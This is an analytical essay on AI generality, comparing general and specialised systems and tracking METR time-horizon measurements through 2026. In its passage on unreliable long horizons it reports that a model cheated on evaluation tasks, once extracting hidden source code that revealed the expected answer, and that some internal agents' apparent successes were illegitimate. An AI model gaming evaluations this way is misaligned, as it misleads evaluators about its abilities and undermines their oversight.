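A single scale works less well when it includes people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added groups of people to Epoch AI's data as if they were models. When it used every benchmark, average people ranked as more capable than experts.

The index treats a benchmark as difficult if models do badly on it. Models had long done badly on VPCT, a visual test on which three volunteers got everything right, so a perfect score there counts as a sign of high capability. Average people had mostly taken tests of this kind, while experts had mostly taken tests such as GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. On GPQA Diamond, people with or working towards doctorates in the relevant field scored 70% to 81%, and equally qualified people from other fields scored 22%. Missing data further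 lowered the experts' ranking relative to the average person. When the researchers assumed that experts would score 100% on the tests that nearly every average person passes, most of the expert groups moved above the average person.

Dropping eight benchmarks that are easy for people put the human groups in a sensible order. On the original scale, average people then scored 0.55, skilled people working outside their field 1.54, experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53. GPT-5, the strongest model in those data, scored 2.81. This comparison holds only for technical questions with definite answers. Removing the tests on which people do best also removes much of the evidence that a job might need something models lack.

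A later version, from August 2026, rates each person or model on four abilities, which roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, science, long tasks carried out as an agent, and older question-answering tests. It predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did. It placed the best models above every group of people in science, about level with skilled non-specialists on long tasks, and below experts on abstract puzzles. The last result is probably out of date, since GPT-6.2 has solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests that define the puzzle ability. The positions of the human groups are also uncertain. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, so the researchers had to make assumptions, including that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently.

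The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests a reason for the mismatch. Human brains are built much like other human brains, and language models much like other language models, so each group has its own common scale, and the two scales correlate only weakly. The essay gives the example of an imagined bat scientist, who would rate human vision as astonishing and human biosonar as terrible. This fits Kelly and colleagues' finding that the kinds of question people find easier tend to be harder for models.

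### Two explanations for the general factor

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would rise together. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers do all of this work for every release because customers want models that can do many things.

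Suppose a company's old model scored 40 in law, coding and medicine, and its new one scores 60 in all three. In the deep world, the company raised one general ability. In the contingent world, it bought three sets of training data, each of which added 20 points in one subject. Both worlds produce the same scores, and therefore the same correlations and principal components. The difference appears only in a fourth subject for which the company bought no data, such as planning funerals, where the new model gains 20 points in the deep world and none in the contingent one. In the argument about jobs, the share of the improvement that carries over is 1 in the deep world and 0 in the contingent one.

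Thomson's idea of overlapping skills suggests a possibility between these two. If planning a funeral uses 60 small skills, and 50 of them are also used in law, coding and medicine, training on those subjects would bring most of the gain. A job that shared only five skills with them would hardly benefit. What carries over would then depend on the job, and no single number would describe it.

Claudiness is modest evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models became very good at agentic coding without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training tasks for particular industries, which would be less necessary in the deep world, where one ability drives everything. However, Epoch AI notes that such training might carry over well to other fields, in which case the spending would fit the deep world too.

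A better test would check whether the general factor predicts scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for. It is hard to know which benchmarks are unusual, because companies don't publish their training data. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could make unusual tasks look harder for models than they generally are.

Some results come close to this test. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have used in the later stages of training. Models also build large programs almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results count against the strictest contingent world, in which nothing carries over. But rare programming languages have a lot in common with popular ones, so the second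 result would also be expected if skills merely overlap.

Researchers can also reduce the effect of preparation by giving every model the same practice on a benchmark before the test. Model rankings then agree much more closely across benchmarks, and a single dimension describes nearly all the differences between models. This supports the idea that models differ in a general capacity to benefit from practice. It is weaker evidence that a model can succeed at a job without practice, because every model got training examples for each test.

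The most direct evidence of how much training in one field carries over to others comes from changing a model's training in that field and measuring the effect on the others, as the reinforcement learning experiments did. They found some transfer and some harm, and much depended on the model and the tasks. These results fit neither complete transfer nor a complete lack of it. Correlations between benchmarks can't settle how much carries over, because they come from finished models whose developers worked on many fields at once.

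### Training on everything

Even in the contingent world, AI could eventually do most jobs. Epoch AI calls the strategy of working on every ability "everything at once", and doubts there is any limit in principle to how many kinds of task developers can include in training. It quotes Steve Newman, who called it a "trillion dollar question" how far developers can get by "simply putting an insane number of things in distribution". Drexler's collection of AI services would grow in much the same way.

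In the deep world, AI gets better every year even at jobs that nobody trains it for, because improvements made for programmers also apply to those jobs at no extra cost. In the contingent world, someone has to pay for every improvement in every field, and progress lasts only as long as investment does. Collecting examples from a rare trade with a few hundred workers might never repay the cost, so those workers could stay ahead of AI long after it had overtaken accountants.

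Developers can't buy many training examples for a job like chief executive. Training a model in negotiation, finance and planning can still help it do the job if abilities overlap, but not if they are separate. Even if they overlap, how much of the job those subjects cover is an open question.

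## Comparisons of specialised and general systems on the same task

If most of a gain in general competence carries over to a given task, general systems should eventually beat systems built for that task alone. General models have overtaken specialised ones in competition programming, mathematics and most work with text. Specialised systems still lead in chess, Go, predicting protein structure, hurricane forecasting and driving.

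### Competition programming

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's own systems on competitive programming problems. The first, o1, is a general model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI turned it into a specialist, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where contestants have ten hours to solve six hard programming problems and may submit up to 50 attempts at each. The company gave o1-ioi more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and added a hand-designed procedure for choosing what to submit. The third, o3, is a later general model with no such procedure.

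o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, along with test inputs to run them on. It grouped programs that gave identical outputs on every test, so that it would not waste its 50 submissions on near-copies. It then ranked the groups using a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned on earlier olympiads.

The table also lists ratings on CodeForces, a programming contest website. A gold medal at the 2024 olympiad required about 360 points out of 600.

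| System | CodeForces rating | Competitors beaten | IOI 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89% | not given |
| o1-ioi, without the selection procedure | 1807 | 93% | 156 |
| o1-ioi, with the procedure | 2214 | 98% | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8% | 396 |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, about three-quarters of them from the procedure and the rest from the extra training. The next general model scored another 510 points higher. On the olympiad problems, a later version of o3 reached its 396 points by making about 1,000 attempts per problem and using a crude rule to choose among them, which was to submit the 50 with the longest reasoning.

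o3 had also learned to check its own work. Suppose a problem asks how many pairs of numbers in a long list add up to 100. A program that tries every pair is easy to get right but too slow for the contest, while a fast one is easy to get wrong. On problems of this sort o3 often wrote both, ran them on small inputs and looked for disagreements. Nobody had designed that step for it, whereas people had designed every step of the procedure for o1-ioi.

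The comparison of o1 and o3 shows that one round of general progress improved results about as much as all the specialist work on the previous model. It does not show that specialisation is useless, because o3 had far more reinforcement learning than o1, and OpenAI did not build an olympiad version of o3 to compare with the plain one. Specialist work can still be worth doing for a model that is behind. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, applied a similar procedure of sampling, grouping and ranking to gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, and reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 olympiad.

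### The mathematics olympiad

In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof was trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

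In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six new olympiad problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both were language models that read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the time limit. However, Google had given its model extra training on theorem proving and some general hints on how to approach olympiad problems.

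### Open problems

Olympiad problems have known solutions, and many resemble older problems. Open problems are a harder test of whether general models can succeed without specialised training, since their answers can't be in the training data.

The clearest case is from May 2026 and concerns the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly 1 apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and two equilateral triangles with sides of length 1 that share a side give five. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that for large n the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI (2026), in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, reported arrangements with at least n¹⁺ᵟ pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above 0. Will Sawin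 has since shown that δ can be 0.014. The model's proof uses deep results from algebraic number theory, a field that few people had thought relevant to points on a plane.

OpenAI says it used a general-purpose model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics, aimed at this problem or given software to search through proof strategies. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes it as a language model trained for general reasoning. Its broad training may have helped, because the solution needed knowledge from two distant fields and a specialist in plane geometry would probably have lacked one of them.

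The next big result came in September, when OpenAI's system settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. It proved that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, because a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can lead to speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked at once in the successful group, running code, reading a stored copy of the internet and sending one another 2.7 million messages. They had the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

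Human researchers steered this work. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. When about 100 agents solved an easier question about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from other problems to this one, showed them that solution, and passed the best ideas between groups. OpenAI also says it thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from two rival mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models. The proofs differ a good deal, so this probably matters little, but it shows how hard it has become to establish what a general model has not been exposed to.

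The same unreleased model produced a much broader set of results in October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* counts 372 families of related results from roughly 4,000 problems attempted, so the model failed on most of them. The successes took little computation, averaging about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium product, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

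Later that month, on 18 October, OpenAI's models had a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, and they had a Lean version the next day, according to Yang Liang (2026) of the Chinese news site DoNews. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, says that waves can focus very sharply only for brief moments, so the focusing is much milder at a typical moment. The proof covers every dimension and implies two other famous conjectures, those of Kakeya and Stein. OpenAI's announcement of the proof, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, also reported results in complexity theory and quantum field theory, a wide range of subjects for one developer's models.

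### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's general model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

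The AI worked less independently here than on the unit distance proof. In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the right place to try them. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." An earlier attempt by Claude had not settled the hypothesis, though Anthropic reports that it produced a new related result. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

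The AI in these cases was general, but the setup around it ranged from a single prompt to many agents or a leading number theorist. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence of what a general model can do with an expert, but weaker evidence that it could replace one.

General models can now also write proofs in Lean, which is AlphaProof's speciality. Besides the Riemann proof, Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had been working on for years.

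### Finance, medicine and law

The best-known specialised language model is BloombergGPT, which the financial data company Bloomberg introduced in March 2023. It had 50 billion parameters, and about half of its 700 billion training tokens came from financial documents. It beat general models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* compared it with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading general model at the time. On questions about company reports that required several steps of arithmetic, GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT got 43%. BloombergGPT kept a small lead at picking out the names of people and organisations. GPT-4 was probably far larger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of breadth from that of scale, though a bank choosing between the two models would not need to separate them.

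Med-PaLM 2, a language model that Google tuned on medical questions, scored 86.5% on a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Microsoft researchers then got 90.2% from GPT-4 without any medical tuning, by choosing good worked examples for the prompt and combining several answers. In law, the software company Harvey reported in 2025 that seven general models had outperformed its original legal system on its own benchmark. These scores measure performance on questions and documents, which are only part of a doctor's or lawyer's work.

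### Where specialised systems still lead

DeepMind's AlphaZero was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. In 2018 it beat the leading chess program, Stockfish, winning 155 games of a thousand, losing 6 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero is sometimes called general because the same learning method also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi. But each game needed its own network, trained from scratch, so each trained system was specialised. The chess network, for example, could not play Go.

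General models have played chess far worse than specialised engines. o3, which outperformed 99.8% of competitors at programming, won a chess tournament for language models in August 2025. Magnus Carlsen, commenting on the final, estimated its rating at roughly 1,200, the level of a casual player, while the best engines are rated above 3,500. Specialised systems also have weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a Go program stronger than any professional, using an encircling strategy that had rarely appeared in the program's training games.

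The leading systems for predicting protein structure are still AlphaFold and programs that build on it. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades, and in 2020 DeepMind made it accurate enough to rival laboratory measurements for many proteins. Chatbots barely compete at this task, so a scientist who asks one for the shape of a new protein would want it to run AlphaFold.

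In hurricane forecasting, specialised AI can be compared with the physics simulations that weather agencies run on supercomputers. During the 2025 Atlantic season, an experimental DeepMind model trained on records of past weather predicted storms' paths more accurately than the leading simulations. The simulations are in one sense more general, since they use physical laws that hold for any atmosphere. The result is good evidence for training directly on a task, but it isn't a comparison with a general AI.

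Self-driving cars come closest to mixing the two approaches. By spring 2025, Waymo, Google's sister company, was giving more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week, using a system built for driving and years of data from its own cars. In 2024 its researchers adapted Gemini to the same task. The resulting model, EMMA, did well on a standard benchmark for planning routes through traffic, but it could process only a few camera images at a time, did not use the laser sensors on Waymo's cars, and needed a lot of computing power.

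### What separates the two groups

Plentiful data and easy checking don't distinguish the tasks where specialised systems do better from those where general models do. A chess program can play itself millions of times, and the result of each game is clear, yet general models do worst at chess. Programming also has plenty of examples and automatic tests, and there general models won. These two conditions seem to determine whether machines of any kind get good at a task.

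The form of the task matters more to which kind of system does better. General models have beaten specialised ones on tasks that can be done entirely in words, symbols or code, but they trail on tasks that involve the positions of atoms, grids of air pressure or a stream of camera images. Misread pictures also caused most of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam*. Proteins are a partial exception, since a protein can be written as a string of letters, but the answer is a shape with thousands of coordinates.

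Speed also matters. A chess engine examines millions of positions a second, while a language model that produces 100 tokens a second and uses 10 tokens per position would examine ten. A car on a motorway covers about 60 metres in two seconds, so a driving system that takes two seconds to decide is dangerous even if it decides well. Speed matters less in mathematics, where an 88-hour wait is acceptable.

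The difference may also arise because developers focus on what customers want. Companies sell language models to programmers and have little to gain from making them good at chess. If this accounts for much of the difference, the present gap in chess shows only that nobody has tried very hard to close it. A few well-known cases can't show how much each factor contributes, particularly since tasks that involve text and allow slow decisions also tend to be commercially valuable.

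In jobs outside mathematics, the important limit may still be whether the work can be checked. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test". *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that this ability doesn't reach far beyond mathematics and code, so that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and struggle to plan a wedding. The two views are closer than they sound, because it is hard to test whether a wedding is good.

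### When the general system uses the specialised one

Many of these comparisons are becoming artificial because general systems can now use specialised ones. OpenAI trained o3 to decide for itself when to use tools, and an agent that can run code could start a chess engine and copy its moves. People can reasonably disagree about whether the general system would then be playing chess. A company that needs to study a protein will be satisfied whether the general system does the work itself or uses a specialised tool, and the second arrangement looks much like the division of labour that Drexler described. Tool use only helps where somebody has already built the tool or the model can build one, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote its own route-finding program for an unfamiliar maze.

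The other complication is more serious for the argument about overtaking people. A system can be called general because of what it can do, even if its developer trained it on the task being compared. Companies use programming contests and mathematics for reinforcement learning, so o3 had a great deal of relevant practice when it beat o1-ioi, which had less practice but better tools for the task. The result would look the same even if the share of general progress that reaches an unpractised task (c in the worked example) were small.

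The unit distance proof is better evidence of carry-over, because the conjecture was open and OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics. But the training data certainly included a great deal of mathematics, and proving a new theorem in a well-documented field still differs from doing a task unlike any in training.

### How Ngo's forecast has fared

In 2020 Ngo expected systems trained on specific tasks to succeed at driving before general systems did, and thought this kind of training might also automate most of medicine, law and mathematics. He was right about driving. In mathematics, specialised systems led at olympiad level for about a year before general models passed them, and general models produced the major results of 2026. Models tuned for medicine and law also led only briefly on written questions in those fields.

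He may have underrated generalisation, the approach he thought would matter most in the long run. He had reserved it for jobs like the chief executive's, where data are scarce, but its first wins have come in fields with an enormous written record. He also separated the two approaches more sharply than developers do. They pre-train one model on a very broad range of data and then train it heavily on mathematics and code, which is task-based training inside a general system. None of these contests tested a general model on work like the chief executive's.

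## Measurements of how fast general competence is rising

Premise 2 of the argument about jobs requires machines' general competence to rise faster than people's, which a contest between two systems can't show. Benchmark scores are also an awkward way to measure this speed, since models soon score near the maximum on each test. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, instead uses the time people need to do a task, a scale with no upper limit.

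### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks that a program can mark, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.

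An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR checks the attempts for cheating and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success, p, from the length of the task, t. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

This is the same S-shaped curve that turned the spam filter's score into a probability, and the fit minimises the same cross-entropy loss. Suppose t is in minutes and the best fit for some AI is α = 4.79 and β = 0.693. With this β, the odds of success halve each time the task's length doubles.

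| Length of task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The AI's 50% horizon is two hours, and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

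### The trend since 2019

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. The table gives METR's estimates for later models, with 95% confidence intervals shown as ranges. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took these estimates from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
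| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The ranges are so wide that the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 is far ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50% reliability but behind it at 80%.

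The long-run trend is much clearer. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every 7 months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. (METR's more exact figure of 196 days gives 3.6-fold.) In January 2026 METR revised its task set, expanding it from 170 tasks to 228. On the new set, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about 7-fold a year.

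The measured growth rate depends on which tasks METR uses. For models released since 2024, the old task set gives a doubling every 109 days, or 10-fold growth a year, and the new set gives one every 89 days, or 17-fold.

Errors in the human times can shift the horizons a lot without much changing how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats these times, which METR takes as exactly known. An error as large as the typical spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. If every task takes people twice as long as METR believes, for example, all the horizons double and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would distort the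 growth rate more. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one such error, which would arise if METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest people.

Equal multiples of the time a task takes humans are not equal steps in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily with each doubling elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth just after GPT-4 was relatively easy to achieve, which makes the later growth more impressive. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that no available scale of AI capability has equal steps, so phrases like "improving exponentially" reflect the scale used as much as the AI being measured.

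He is right that a sevenfold longer horizon doesn't mean sevenfold greater competence. But Premise 2 requires only a comparison with people, and the horizon is measured in human time. The time an expert needs for a given programming task changes little from year to year unless she uses AI. On tasks like METR's, machines are clearly improving faster than people.

### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

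METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, so if a model succeeds at nearly all the shorter ones, its measured horizon depends on a few results and the assumed shape of the curve. The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, because METR measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

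The shortage of tasks was already a problem at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* argues that in 2025 the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, a range for which METR had only 14 tasks. The subjects of these tasks were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, even by accident. One commenter replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on the previous six years and on similar trends in other data. That is a good defence of the trend, but it doesn't help establish how capable a particular model is.

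Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures (its usual rule), 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

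This model was an extreme case but not the only one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to Metavert, the report found that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. If an agent seems to succeed at 60% of tasks of some length and 16% of those successes are false, its real success rate is about 50%. On the curve in the worked example, removing the false successes would shorten the horizon by a third. At recent growth rates, the horizon recovers that much in two or three months, so cheating on this scale can't account for the trend.

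METR published new measurements in November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Extending the 131-day doubling trend from Claude Opus 4.5 gives about 34 hours for November 2026, so a working week is close to what the older measurements predicted, even though METR has since changed the tasks.

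### Growth of the Epoch index

METR's time horizon is based on one organisation's software tasks, but a broader measure shows a similar acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. It dates a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the first reasoning models and with AI companies' growing use of reinforcement learning.

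The acceleration appears larger or smaller depending on the starting point. DeepMind's Gopher, from December 2021, has an index of 104, GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 has 127, and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 has 154. That is about 10 points a year before April 2024 and 17 after. But the original GPT-4 already had an index of 126 in March 2023, so if the measurement starts there, progress seems to almost stop for a year and then speed up sharply.

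### Horizons outside software

METR has also compared horizons across domains and found similar exponential growth in each, though the horizons themselves differed greatly in length. It expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model might complete day-long tasks in one occupation but fail at ten-minute tasks in another.

Equal growth in AI's time horizons across domains would be enough to support the claim about "any given job". A domain where the horizon is 16 times shorter than in software is four doublings behind, since 2⁴ = 16. Four doublings take about 17 months at the rate since 2023, or 28 months at the older rate. Jobs would then differ mostly in when AI could do them.

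Growth rates may also differ between domains. Suppose AI has a 16-hour time horizon in software, doubling every 4 months, and a one-hour horizon in some other domain.

| Growth in the other domain | Horizon there reaches 16 hours | Software's lead by then |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months | after 16 months | 16-fold |
| Doubles every 8 months | after 32 months | 256-fold |
| Doubles every 12 months | after 48 months | 4,096-fold |
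| Doubles twice, then stops | never | keeps growing |

In the second and third rows, AI still reaches 16-hour tasks, though it never catches up with its own performance in software. The human standard here is fixed, unlike in the earlier worked example, so any steady growth will eventually pass it. Growth can fall short if it stops too soon, as in the last row. METR's comparison can't rule this out for domains it didn't measure, and no one can measure a domain without scoreable tasks.

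The horizon a machine needs for a job depends on the length of the job's separate tasks, not on how long the job lasts. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. By the same reasoning, someone who answers customers' calls all year is doing ten-minute tasks, and a machine would need only a short horizon, but very high reliability, to replace her. An engineer who spends a year on one design, where each correction exposes another fault, is doing something much closer to a year-long task.

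For the models in the table, the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon, a gap of about 2 to 3.3 doublings. If both keep growing at the rate since 2023, the 80% horizon will take about 9 to 14 months to reach today's 50% horizon. Many employers want reliability closer to 99%, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. METR expects a similar trend at 99%, but nobody has checked this.

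### Clean tasks and messy work

The usual objection to these measurements is that METR's tasks are too tidy, because each one is self-contained, has clear instructions and can be marked by a program. METR agrees, and agents did worse on messier tasks in its first study. A program can also pass every automatic test and still be unacceptable to colleagues. In a later METR study, agents' results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

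The people whom METR times also know little about the project, like new employees or freelancers. Someone who has worked on the same program for years might need 20 minutes for a task that takes a newcomer two hours. An AI with a two-hour horizon therefore matches the newcomer, but may not be much use to the experienced worker.

The November update shows how uneven the abilities are. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described a similar split in the spring. Agents finished software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker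 where the work required strategic judgement or anticipating an opponent, both of which are needed for much of a chief executive's work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap between AI's time horizons on benchmarks and in companies' own research, using figures released by OpenAI and Google. METR has not measured many recent models, so he estimated their horizons from their scores on the Epoch index. At 80% success, his estimates are 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the horizon in Google's. He estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading model in September 2026, while the companies' central figures are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

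A factor of 33 is large, but it is within the range that METR expects between different kinds of work, and it is only five doublings. Some of it may also come from what the companies count. If 15% of real requests are impossible for anyone, an AI has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon will be very short however good it is. (Naam discusses this objection and others in an addendum.)

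His other finding, which is harder to answer, is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend would suggest. Real work may trail the benchmark by a constant lag of about two years, or its horizon may be growing more slowly, in which case the gap will widen, as in the lower rows of the table. Four months of data from one company can't settle which is happening, but a few more years of such figures would be more useful than another benchmark.

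### Extrapolating the trend

METR fits an exponential curve because it matches the data up to 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because the early part of such a curve also looks exponential, and tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. The exponential fit is therefore no evidence that growth will last, which premise 3 requires.

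There is good reason to expect at least a slowdown. If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration of 2024, companies may have achieved it by quickly raising the share of their computing spent on this kind of training. A company that raises that share from 1% to 10% in one year and to nearly 100% in the next can't raise it tenfold again, so it then has to buy more computing overall. A training run that costs $1 billion and triples in price every year would cost $243 billion five years later.

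A moderate slowdown would delay a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, by only a little over a year. Reaching it from a 40-hour horizon takes between five and six doublings, which is about two years at 131 days per doubling and a little over three at the earlier pace of 7 months. Machines would never reach it only if growth stopped first.

Recent forecasts based on the trend have mostly been too slow. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year, with 40 hours as the upper end of her likely range. By March, after the first results for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this already felt much too conservative (Cotra, 2026). Another forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that horizons on tasks that models do without writing out any reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach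 about 30 by the end of the decade. Within months, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

AI may now be helping to speed up AI progress. METR examined Anthropic from inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the speedup is probably due to AI doing research on AI. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

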